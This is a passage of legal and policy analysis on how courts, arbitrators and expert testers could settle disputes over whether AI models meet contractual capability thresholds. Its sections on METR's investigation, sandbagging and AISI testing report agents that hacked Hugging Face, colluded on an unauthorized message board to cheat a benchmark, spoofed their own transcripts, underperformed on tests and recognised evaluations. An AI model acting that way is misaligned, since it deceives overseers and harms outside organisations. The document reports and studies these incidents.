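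The parties cannot rely on labels either. In *Georgia Security Solutions, LLC v. NewCBN, LLC*, decided in August 2026, Laster (2026) held that an accountant was an expert even though the contract called the accountant's decision "an arbitration award". The court would first decide which period to measure and whether the buyer had broken its promises, and the accountant would then do the arithmetic. In September 2025, in a dispute over whether a clinical trial had triggered a payment, another Delaware court read a clause as arbitration even though it called the decision-maker an expert. Morris James (2026), a law firm, explains that the court did so because both sides could present their case and the decision could create liability.

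A party's own statements in court can also commit it to arbitration. The sellers of a video game company told a court that there was "no dispute" that they had agreed to arbitrate. They later argued that the accountant was only an expert, not an arbitrator, but Traynor (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB*, held them to their earlier position.

Laster cites a survey that found Delaware's distinction in only 24 states, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether an expert's decision counts as arbitration under federal law. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, advises drafters to specify the expert's role, the terms the expert may interpret, the remedies available and who decides whether a dispute falls within the expert's authority. Otherwise, parties who hired an accountant to stay out of court may have to argue before both at once.

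### When a wrong answer still counts

English courts generally hold the parties to an expert's decision even if it is wrong, as long as the expert followed the instructions and nobody committed fraud. Under the usual test, from *Nikko Hotels v MEPC* (1991), a wrong decision binds the parties only if the expert answered the question they had asked.

A court can hold an expert strictly to the method named in the contract. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), a contract for gasoil named a method for measuring density, and the inspector used a newer, more accurate one. The Court of Appeal held that the result did not bind the parties, whether or not the change of method had affected it. An AI tester who replaced the contract's version of a benchmark with an improved one would risk producing a result that did not bind the parties either. Competent engineers often make such substitutions, so a contract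 should expressly forbid or allow them.

Arbitrators' mistakes are even harder to correct. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for fraud or corruption, evident partiality, misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or a decision that exceeded the arbitrators' powers. It can't set one aside just because the arbitrators got the facts wrong. In the video game case, Traynor recounts an earlier dispute in which the accounting firm BDO, acting as arbitrator, refused to consider an inventory write-down that Viacom said would change the result by $200 million. The court let the award stand and found no misconduct "even if BDO's decision on that issue was incorrect".

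Companies cannot simply write broader court review into their contract. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and tenant had agreed that a court could overturn an award if the arbitrator's findings of fact lacked substantial evidence or the legal conclusions were wrong. The US Supreme Court held that the parties could not add to the Federal Arbitration Act's list of grounds for overturning an award, although it left open other routes, such as state law. Companies can also agree to a private appeal, such as the one offered by the American Arbitration Association, whose optional rules allow challenges to clearly erroneous findings of fact.

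England's Arbitration Act 1996 also protects arbitrators' findings of fact from appeal. A party can challenge an award if the arbitrators lacked jurisdiction or if a serious irregularity caused substantial injustice. A party can sometimes appeal on a point of English law, but many contracts exclude that right, often by adopting an arbitration institution's rules.

So if three arbitrators misread a log and find that a model passed, the loser will probably be bound by that finding in either country. Two companies that mainly want to end the dispute may accept that risk. A start-up whose survival depends on one finding would be reckless to accept it, unless it has also secured a right to appeal.

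### The Google search committee

Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and creates a five-member technical committee to help carry this out. The committee, which Google pays for in full, recommends data security standards, audits the competitors and investigates complaints. Its members need expertise in some mixture of software, information retrieval, AI, economics, behavioral science and data privacy, according to SBC News (2025).

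The committee mostly advises. The plaintiffs (the federal government and a group of states) make many of the decisions, Google can object to recommendations, and Mehta rules on what the judgment means. This avoids the difficulty in Terrell's case, because the specialists never make the final decision on legal questions.

The committee has been slow to start. MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026) reports that Mehta appointed the parties' three nominees, Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, on January 21, 2026. The parties then disagreed about pay. According to PYMNTS, the plaintiffs wanted full-time members paid like senior Silicon Valley executives, and Google objected. The three could not start until March 30, after months of negotiation over confidentiality, indemnity and terms of service. The US Department of Justice's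 *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) adds that on May 4 the agreement on access to source code was still unsigned, and the committee had waited a month for Google to name an employee it could interview about security. This is the plaintiffs' account, but Mehta had expected set-up to take a year of the judgment's six-year term.

The first three members chose the other two, Yale professor Dirk Bergemann and technology executive CJ Saretto, and Mehta approved them, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. By then the parties were fighting over how much of its competitors' confidential information Google could see. *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (May, 2026) reports that in June Mehta said Google deserved more information about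 the committee and predicted that later disputes could be resolved "very quickly". Both sides have appealed the judgment, but the committee's work continues in the meantime, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Google, DOJ appeal remedies decision as US judge hires technical committee* (2026).

A standing expert panel makes sense when questions will keep coming, but not for one question about one model. If a settlement required a developer to test every new model over a six-year period, for example, the start-up cost would be spread over many tests, and the members would already have their passwords and security clearances when later models arrived.

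### Cases take longer than models last

In 2026 the leading developers have been replacing their best models every few months. The table shows how many new models one developer would have released between the filing of each lawsuit and the first decision, at a rate of roughly one every three months. In the Newman case, an inventor sought a patent on a machine that he said put out more energy than it took in. Auris made the surgical robot in the Johnson & Johnson earnout dispute, and Stillfront bought the video game company.

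| Case | Filed | First decision | Approximate time | New models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akorn | April 2018 | October 2018 | 5 months | 1 |
| Musk v. OpenAI (federal suit) | August 2024 | May 2026, on a time limit | 21 months | 7 |
| Stillfront (arbitration) | October 2021 | March 2024 | 29 months | 9 |
| Auris | October 2020 | September 2024 | 47 months | 15 |
| Newman | 1983 | 1988 | 5 years | 20 |

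Akorn shows that courts can move quickly when they have a reason to, though they can't do so in every case. With a merger on hold, the judge held a full trial on complicated technical facts and wrote a very long opinion in less than six months. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision that December.

Stillfront is the discouraging case. Its contract gave the accountant 30 days, but the dispute took more than four years. The parties spent the first year arguing in court about whether the accountant could hear it. They hired him in November 2022 and then exchanged evidence for about a year, including more than 10,000 pages from the buyer. He ruled in March 2024, a court confirmed the award a year later, and the last appeal ended in February 2026.

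Once the tasks exist, a test could be over in a day or two, because the clause in the previous section limits each task to 24 hours and copies of a model can work on all 300 at once. Nearly all of the delay in these cases came from disputes about who could decide, what they could see and who would pay them. The parties can settle most of these questions before they sign.

A court can still decide years later whether version 4 passed on June 1, provided somebody has kept that version, and it can then award money. A ruling that late is much less useful to a licensee that needs to know this week whether it may go on using the model.

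### When a party cannot wait

A party in a hurry can ask for an early trial. Delaware's Court of Chancery grants one if the claim looks at least arguable and the threat of irreparable harm is serious enough to justify the extra cost and disruption. Irreparable harm means damage that money paid later would not properly fix. An early trial produces a decision on the facts, as it did for Akorn, but both sides have to gather their evidence in a few months.

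An interim injunction, which orders someone to do something or to stop until the trial, is faster. In US federal courts, the applicant must show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. On the merits, English courts usually require only a serious question to be tried. The judge then considers whether money would be an adequate remedy and where the balance of convenience lies. The applicant normally has to promise to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to have been wrong.

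It is hard for a party to show that it is likely to win a dispute over a capability that nobody neutral has tested yet. The easiest order to get is therefore one that keeps things as they are, such as an order that stops a developer from deleting the disputed version. Musk asked for much more when he tried to halt OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because he had not shown that he was likely to succeed. She offered an early trial instead, but even that did not start for more than a year.

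If the contract requires arbitration, a party may need an urgent order before any arbitrators have been appointed. Many institutions will appoint a temporary one, called an emergency arbitrator, within a day or two. The International Chamber of Commerce's rules aim for an order within 15 days of the arbitrator receiving the file. The applicant must show that the matter cannot wait for the full tribunal, and usually also a plausible case and a risk of irreparable harm. The order binds only the parties, and the full tribunal can change it later. Enforcement varies by country, although since August 2025 English courts have had express powers to help enforce an emergency arbitrator's orders. An expert appointed under a contract usually cannot make urgent orders, so a party who needs one would have to go to court.

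### Finding experts without ties to a laboratory

Most of the people who know best how to get top performance out of a frontier model learned it at a company that builds one. Many of the others rely on such companies for research money, computing time or early access to models. A panel deciding whether OpenAI's latest model has passed a capability threshold would need members who understand such models and have no stake in the answer, and there may be few such people.

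The Google judgment suggests how much a strict rule can limit members' careers. Without the judge's approval, committee members may not work for Google or any competitor while they serve or for a year afterward, and "competitor" includes anyone who offers generative AI products in the United States. The members asked for a clearer definition. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), filed jointly with Google in August, proposes a list that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Perplexity and SpaceXAI. A mid-career engineer who joined the committee would give up most of the obvious next employers for a year, which may be why the plaintiffs wanted to pay so well. The court still filled all five seats.

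Accountancy has a milder form of the same problem, and courts tolerate it. Shortly after BDO took on the Stillfront arbitration, the buyer's law firm exchanged twelve emails with it about a separate job. The arbitrator was copied in, and nobody told the sellers. Traynor still upheld the award, because the sellers needed to show an undisclosed relationship "powerfully suggestive of bias" and the job had come to nothing. The lower court had called the firms "repeat players" in the same small field. An AI specialist who once consulted for a party's competitor would probably survive a challenge under that standard.

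The parties have to deal with conflicts of interest before they appoint anyone. The Stillfront contract required an accounting firm with no "material relationship" with the buyer, the company it bought or the sellers' representative, but did not mention their lawyers. A contract about an AI model should also cover major investors, cloud providers and direct competitors. It should state how far back relationships count, ban shareholdings, require disclosure of research funding and forbid talks about employment until some months after the decision. A current salary from a laboratory should disqualify a candidate, but an old research grant need only be disclosed, because excluding everyone who has ever taken a laboratory's money would rule out too many good people.

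The usual alternative is to accept some partiality and balance it. Each side nominates one member, and the two nominees choose a neutral chair, or an institution does if they cannot agree. Each nominee can explain the technology to the chair and object when the other overstates something. However, the chair may end up deciding alone. In 2010, the arbitration scholar Albert Jan van den Berg looked at about 150 investment arbitration decisions and found 34 dissents by party-appointed arbitrators, nearly all in favor of the side that had appointed the dissenter. This does not prove bias, since parties pick people who already share their views, but it is a good reason to spend more effort choosing the chair than the nominees.

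The chair can come from outside a laboratory, since a retired judge or a statistician can run a fair process and recognize a bad sample. Qualified people are also easier to find when the question is narrower. Far more people could check whether a program passed 240 tests than could say with authority whether a system is AGI.

### A license that ends at a threshold

Suppose a developer licenses its models to a cloud company under Delaware law, and the license ends once one of the developer's models passes 240 of 300 secret coding tasks. The developer reports a score of 246 and cuts off access. The cloud company objects that 11 of the passes relied on a tool the contract does not list, and that the "model" was really four models used in turn. It also suspects that the developer had already used up its last permitted attempt and hid the failure. It wants its access restored and compensation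 for lost profits.

An expert can settle the point about the tool by reading the transcripts. If all 11 passes are disallowed, the score falls to 235, the threshold was not met and the other objections hardly matter. Those objections matter a great deal if only five are disallowed, because the score is then 241. Whether four models taking turns are "a model" is a question about the contract, so a Delaware judge could decide it afresh regardless of the expert's opinion. The expert can look for the hidden attempt only if the contract gives her access to the developer's records, and she cannot restore the service or award lost profits.

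Arbitrators can decide the whole dispute. They can order the developer to produce its test records, interpret the word "model", restore access and award damages. They would have more trouble getting logs from an outside company that hosted the test. If they misread the transcripts and arrive at 235 when the right figure is 241, the developer will probably have no way to reopen the decision.

A judge can do everything the arbitrators can, and can also compel the hosting company and bring in others with a stake in the license. An appeals court would correct a mistake about the meaning of "model" and perhaps a clear mistake about the score. But a court case would take longer and be more public, with some argument in open court about how the developer's best model works. If the cloud company claimed damages before a jury, the jurors might decide how many of the 11 passes to count and never reveal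 the number. The judge would still decide whether to restore access.

A standing committee would be a waste for one test. It would be worthwhile if the license ran for six years and the developer released a model every three months, because the same people could run all 24 tests with the same tools. Someone would still have to rule on the four models.

The best arrangement for this license is probably for the contract to name a tester to determine the score, leave everything else to arbitrators, and make the tester's count binding on them. The contract should also keep the service running until the arbitrators rule, with the cloud company paying the usual price. Otherwise, the cloud company could win after a year and have no customers left.

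## Getting access to the disputed system and testing it

In the license example, the developer and the cloud company had agreed on a test before their dispute began. Many contracts have no terms for testing, so the parties have to design a test after they have stopped trusting each other. A US judge oversaw that process in the 1980s, in a dispute between an inventor and the Patent Office over a machine that would have violated the laws of physics if it had worked.

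### Newman's energy machine

Joseph Newman, an inventor from Lucedale, Mississippi, applied in 1980 for a patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". According to *Newman v. Quigg* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1988), the device ran on a pack of ordinary batteries and had a magnet weighing 90 to 500 pounds that rotated beside or inside a coil of copper wire, by one account 55 miles long. The Patent Office's appeal board called the device a perpetual motion machine and therefore impossible. Newman sued in January 1983.

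The judge first appointed William Schuyler, a former head of the Patent Office, as special master, someone who investigates an issue for a court and reports back. Schuyler had reports of several tests, some from universities, in which the machine seemed to put out more electricity than its batteries supplied. He also had a government scientist's opinion that this was "impossible". According to *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, Schuyler found "overwhelming" evidence that the prototype did what Newman claimed and "no contradictory factual evidence". Kramer (1988), in *In Re Newman*, adds that a NASA physicist who had volunteered to help the Patent Office ended up convinced by the machine.

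Schuyler's finding looks foolish now, but the only measurements he had came from Newman's side. The Patent Office had no test results of its own and argued only from theory. Newman said the office had turned down his offers to let it test the machine, but the judge later concluded that Newman had resisted every attempt at outside testing.

The judge rejected some of Schuyler's findings and sent the application back for a second examination, which it also failed. In June 1985, at the judge's suggestion, the Patent Office demanded the machine under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets one side inspect or test things the other side holds. It wanted the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, to keep the machine for at least seven months. Newman would have to hand it over before anyone had designed the tests, could not bring an expert to watch,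 and might get it back in pieces. The judge cut the time to 30 days and allowed one extra observer at the final tests, but he let the Bureau destroy the machine without warning if necessary.

Newman appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals. In *In re Newman* (1986), the court upheld the decision to test but changed the terms. The Bureau could not dismantle or destroy the machine without Newman's consent. Kramer explains that taking it apart might show why it worked, but the Patent Office only needed to know whether it did. The judges also expected both sides to attend the tests and receive the data, and they noted that a Bureau spokesman had criticized the machine to the press before the Bureau had tested it.

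A machine reached the Bureau's laboratory in Maryland on January 24, 1986. Robert Hebner, who led the tests, wrote to ask how to operate it and where to measure its energy output. Newman's lawyer sent back four pages of Newman's self-published book. The only relevant passage described a fluorescent tube that glowed at perhaps a tenth of full brightness when connected across the machine's coil, so Hebner decided to measure the output across the coil. On February 10 Newman came to set the machine up himself. He connected it to an electrical ground at a wall outlet and started the magnet by hand. Hebner asked him where he wanted the output measured. Newman's lawyer advised him not to answer, and they left.

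On March 20 the Bureau published its test protocol, which called for measuring output with resistors across the coil and included a diagram showing the ground connection. Newman did not respond. He had insisted on having observers at every test, but in three months nobody came on his behalf.

Hebner's team recorded 77 measurements of Joseph Newman's machine. The input exceeded the output every time, and the machine's efficiency (output divided by input) ranged from 27% to 77%. The top figure is a raw reading from a method that read about ten points too high. *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device* (Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse, 1986) gives the corrected value as 67%, give or take 6 points. The machine ran most efficiently with fresh tape on its rotating switch, so the team replaced the tape often. They also filtered out sharp electrical spikes that upset their input meters, and measured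 the power the filter removed at less than 3%. That error favored Newman because it made the input look smaller than it was.

Newman did not attend the trial in December 1986 or testify. His main witness, the physicist Roger Hastings, said that the most important output was the spikes, which might be recharging the batteries. Newman's patent application had not mentioned the spikes. His lawyer criticized the Bureau for grounding the machine and filtering out the spikes, although Newman had grounded it himself. The judge called these efforts "specious" and inferred that Newman had known the results would go against him. He found that the Bureau had "measured accurately what it set out to measure". The Federal Circuit upheld the judgment in 1989.

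The judge was surely right about the machine, but the Bureau never timed how long a battery lasted, even though Newman's witnesses had mostly described batteries that lasted much longer than they should have. The Bureau did check which way the power was flowing, and the net flow was out of the batteries, which makes recharging very unlikely. Still, if Newman had answered Hebner's question in February, the Bureau could have added a battery test at almost no extra cost. In a dispute where the science was less settled, the same failure to answer could have led the court to rely on a careful test that measured the wrong thing.

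### Agreeing what to measure

Most AI disputes raise a question like Hebner's unanswered one. Suppose a company says its model can find security flaws in software. The model might list a real flaw among fifty false alarms, or it might prove the flaw with a working attack. If the parties have not said which of these counts as finding a flaw, each will choose the one that suits it after seeing the results.

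When a contract does not include a test protocol, a judge or arbitrator could order one on terms like these.

1. Within 14 days, each side states in writing what the model must do, where the tester should look for the result and what counts as success. A side that does not answer cannot object on those points later.
2. Each side also describes the set-up it thinks the contract calls for, including tools, prompts, attempts, time and spending. If the two differ, the tester runs both.
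3. The tester sends both sides a draft protocol and allows 14 days for objections. The judge or arbitrator rules on any that remain.
4. Each side may send an expert to watch. The tester reports every run, including those that crashed or that it stopped early, and gives the reason.
5. Nobody changes the protocol once the scored runs have begun.

Under the first term, the judge in Newman's case would not have had to infer anything from silence. The term could be harsh on a party that discovers a real flaw in the test halfway through, so the order should allow late objections to problems that neither side could have noticed beforehand.

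### Getting access to a model

Newman could ship his machine to be tested, but an AI developer keeps its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on its own computers, and anyone who copies them has the model. Copyright suits against AI companies are the largest source of experience with getting access without copying.

In a suit by authors against OpenAI in California, the parties agreed in 2024 on rules for inspecting the company's training data. The authors' lawyers and experts would work in a secure room at OpenAI's office, on a computer with no internet connection, and could not bring phones or cameras. In a similar suit in New York, OpenAI gave newspapers' experts remote computers to search the data. In November 2024 the newspapers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased much of the experts' work from one of these computers. OpenAI recovered a lot of it, but without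 the original file names and folders. The newspapers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change the newspapers had requested. Inspectors who work on the other side's computers should keep a copy of their results where that side cannot change or delete it.

The New York plaintiffs also wanted to see what ChatGPT had told its users. They first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the relevant results. The court ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. A full random sample can show how often something happens, while search results include only what somebody thought to search for. If ChatGPT did something once in every million conversations, the sample would contain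 about 20 examples.

Logs are good evidence of what a model did for ordinary users, but not of what it would have done with a better prompt, so settling a capability dispute usually requires running the model. Somebody first has to preserve the right version, including the weights, hidden instructions, tools, safety filters and the software that runs the model, because its results depend on all of them. An early order should require the developer to keep all of these and record a digital fingerprint of each file, so that the tester can later confirm that nothing has changed. Even a government tester can end up with the wrong version. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated the safety system on GPT-5.5 several times during one government test, and that a configuration problem kept the testers from checking the final version.

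The weights are safest on the developer's own computers, but the developer might then see the secret tasks or quietly substitute a better model. A neutral data center solves both problems but costs more. For most commercial disputes, records of inputs and outputs, model fingerprints and an observer in the room are probably enough.

Some tests also produce dangerous results. If a model breaks into a simulated bank, the transcript shows how to do it. A judge can seal the transcript, let only named experts read it and publish just the score. Containing the model itself is harder. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A university laboratory running such a test for a court would want to know who would pay for any resulting harm.

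### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI asked two outside organizations, the AI evaluator METR and Redwood Research, to analyze what the agents had done, and the two organizations published 91 pages of analysis in August (Fortune, 2026). Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

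Investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, had used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the benchmark they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

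Few litigants get access this good, but OpenAI set the terms. It limited the investigation to July 7 to 13, although some of the activity fell outside those dates, and it could redact the report. The investigators stated that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They worked without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

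A bigger limitation was that the investigators could not run the main model. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, about 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that the report calls HPIM, and OpenAI had cut off access to it even for its own researchers. The investigators could read what HPIM had done, but they could not change one condition and rerun it to see whether it would do the same again. Their report is therefore strong evidence of what happened that week, but much weaker evidence of what would have prevented it.

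Some agents had also found ways to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A court should therefore ask for a second record that the model could not reach, such as the network's own traffic logs. The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6, a version of which had taken a small part in the attack. In one case, GPT-5.6 failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was plainly deceptive. A party using this method in court should have people check a random sample of the AI's readings and preferably use another company's model.

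The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the serious ones, or at least review the company's work. A judge could go further and choose the dates.

### What one success proves

One sound demonstration, free of hidden help, proves that a system can do something. With an AI model, hidden help might be a person steering it, an answer in its training data or a flaw in the scoring program. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a tester should read the transcripts of successful runs before counting them.

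The ExploitGym scores obtained with the universal cheat were worthless as evidence that the agents could solve the tasks in the intended way. The attack was still very strong evidence that they could break into a real company's computers.

The cleanest demonstrations are in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even a slightly better approximate answer is extremely hard to find. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so anyone can rerun the check, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). If a payment had depended on such a proof, a judge would have needed an expert only to confirm that the Lean statement matched the conjecture the parties meant and that the proof assumed nothing improper.

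The same proof would settle much less if the contract had promised "a model that can do the work of a research mathematician". It does not show how often the model fails, what the attempt cost or whether the model can choose a problem worth solving. A proof checker can only verify a precise statement, and most commercial promises are much less precise than a theorem.

Failures are weaker evidence than successes. If a model fails 300 independent attempts in a row, its true success rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. (A common rule of thumb divides three by the number of attempts to get a 95% upper limit.) But this is very little evidence of how the model would do with a different prompt or an extra tool. Newman's 77 failures were convincing because a well-tested theory predicted every one of them and the team had looked for the best conditions, whereas there is no comparable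 theory of what an AI model cannot do.

Experts who say an AI system cannot do something deserve less trust than the physicists did. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. By December, two models had beaten a much better secured network, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Proving that a model cannot do something is very hard, so a party facing that burden would do better to negotiate a clause that requires only that the model fail a specified test.

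### 112 out of 200

Suppose a contract requires a model to handle at least 50% of a certain type of customer request, but doesn't say how to test it. The seller tries the model on 200 randomly chosen requests and it succeeds on 112. The buyer runs its own test on another 200 and gets 88 successes.

| | Seller's set-up | Buyer's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 112 of 200 | 88 of 200 |
| Success rate | 56% | 44% |
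| 95% interval | 49% to 63% | 37% to 51% |
| Chance that the true rate is at least 50% | About 95% | About 5% |

The true rate is what the model would score over an unlimited number of similar requests. A 95% interval is calculated with a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95 out of 100 such tests. The last row assumes that every possible rate was equally plausible before the test.

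In an ordinary civil case, the seller has to show only that a true rate of 50% or more is more likely than not, and on its own test the probability is about 95%. That should be enough, even though the buyer's statistician will correctly point out that the seller's interval includes 49%, so the seller has not shown "with 95% confidence" that the model meets the requirement. The interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so excluding everything below 50% takes a probability of about 97.5%. With 200 requests, any score from 101 to 113 would meet the civil standard but not the statistician's. Scientists use the stricter standard to avoid announcing false discoveries, while a civil court usually treats a mistake against either side as equally bad.

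The seller's score of 112 out of 200 could be weaker evidence than it appears, for two reasons. If the 200 attempts were 40 requests tried five times each, and the model nearly always got the same result on repeats, the interval would widen to about 41% to 71%. The seller may also have run the test many times and reported only the best score, which is why the rewritten $50 million clause limited the Company to two tests.

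A party may be allowed to withhold tests that didn't support its case. In the authors' suit against OpenAI, a judge ruled in August 2024 that the authors had to disclose the prompts behind the ChatGPT answers in their complaint, but could keep their unsuccessful attempts private as part of their lawyers' preparation. Since a court may see only the favorable results, it has good reason to give little weight to either side's private tests and order a joint one.

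Luck probably isn't the main problem in this example, because a gap of 12 points or more would appear less than 2% of the time if both sides had used equivalent set-ups. A judge who added the results together would get 200 out of 400, or 50%, which describes a set-up nobody used. Testing more requests would not help either. With 2,000 each and the same rates, the intervals would shrink to 54% to 58% and 42% to 46%, and each side would be more certain of its own result.

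The dispute is about elicitation, which is how each side got the model to do the task. Suppose the seller gave the model an hour per request and a search tool, and the buyer gave it ten minutes and no search. A neutral tester can run all four combinations of time limit and search access on the same 1,000 requests.

| | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 56% | 54% |
| Ten minutes | 46% | 44% |

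The time limit accounts for ten of the 12 points, so the judge now has to decide only whether the contract promised an answer within ten minutes, not which side has the better engineers. The judge may be able to tell from the emails the parties exchanged before signing, or from how long customers were willing to wait.

When the New York Times showed that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and prompts that ordinary users would not write. The number of attempts is evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, but it doesn't refute the claim that it can. Computing time can matter as much as prompts. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing time changed the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

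### Models that hold back

Sandbagging means performing below true ability on a test. A company can make its own model do this by giving it poor prompts or too little time, and it may have a motive. A buyer that owes a start-up's founders a payment if the model reaches a milestone would save money if the model failed, and a developer might avoid a safety rule that applies only to stronger models. Ordinary evidence, such as earlier test results, can expose this fairly well. If the model scored 80% on the company's internal tests before the dispute and 44% on its courtroom test, the company would need to explain the difference.

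A model might also perform below its ability because of its training, without anyone at the company intending it. In December 2025 AISI reported on an exercise testing ten methods of detecting such underperformance. One team trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them. A little extra training on correct answers did bring out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

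Extra training changes the model being tested, so a developer might object to it by citing the ruling that protected Newman's machine. The objection is weaker for a model than for a machine, since the tester can train a copy and leave the original intact. But the judge would still have to decide whether the contract concerns the model as delivered or the model after more training.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The figure does not undermine every capability test, because a model that recognizes a test may still try its best rather than deliberately underperform. It matters much more if the parties disagree about how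 a model behaves unsupervised, for example whether it would use passwords it had no permission to use. Good behavior from a model that thinks it is being watched is weak evidence of how it behaves with customers.

AISI also found that the best models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading a model's reasoning is becoming less useful as a check. Disguising the test is also difficult. In April 2026 the institute put an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. A random sample of logs from ordinary use, like the one in the New York case, is probably the best available comparison for the test results.

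### When the test conditions become the argument

On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

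Suppose an insurance policy lets the insurer raise its price once "any AI model can break into a well-defended company network without human help". The insurer sends its customer the report and a larger bill. The customer could point out that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that nobody was defending the network during the attack, and that a setup error had given the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The customer might also ask whether any runs were not completed, and why.

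Luck would be an unconvincing explanation for 12 successes in a row. Even a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of achieving that.

The setup error is the easiest to deal with, although it sounds the most damaging. An expert can read the transcripts to see whether the successful runs used the extra access. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access and still failed, the access was not enough by itself. AISI could also correct the error and repeat the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run, so 12 more runs would cost about $2,000 in computing.

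AISI states that its results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are for the public. Whether this matters depends on the contract. If the policy is about what a model can do at all, the insurer wins this point. If it is about the products criminals can buy, the test should have left the safeguards on, or the insurer should show that criminals can get around them.

The customer's best argument is that nobody was defending the test network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose security design had been reviewed and which had no deliberately planted way in. Many companies have less secure networks. But a company that pays people to watch for intruders at night could reasonably say that a network with nobody watching it is not "well-defended", and repeating the same test wouldn't prove it wrong.

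## Weighing experts who disagree

If the insurer and its customer took their argument about Zero Energy to court, each would hire an expert. Both experts could be honest and well qualified and still disagree about whether the test is a good guide to a company with security staff on duty. A US judge would first decide whether each expert may testify and later, if there is no jury, which one to believe.

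### Deciding who may testify

The first stage comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that two families blamed for their children's birth defects. More than 30 published studies had found no such effect in humans, but the families' experts drew the opposite conclusion from animal tests, chemical comparisons and a reanalysis of the published data. The Court told trial judges to check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the opinion. It suggested they consider whether the method can be and has been tested, how often it goes wrong, whether any standards control its use, whether other specialists have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it. Judges need not use all of these factors. Since 1999 they have also had to screen engineers and other practical experts, which would include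 a software tester who relies mainly on experience.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony probably meets four requirements: it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. A December 2023 amendment made explicit that "probably" means more likely than not. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, says many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury as questions of weight. A judge who thinks it only 45% likely that an expert had enough data must now exclude the opinion.

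A judge can admit testimony from two experts who contradict each other, because the judge mainly checks their methods, and competent people using sound methods often disagree.

### A benchmark score under the Daubert factors

Take an expert who testifies that a model "can do the work of a junior programmer" because it scored 85% on a coding benchmark.

The score itself is easy to test, because anyone with the same model version, tasks and settings can run the benchmark again. Testing the statement about junior programmers is harder. Someone would have to give the model and junior programmers the same ordinary work and compare the results, which few benchmark designers have done.

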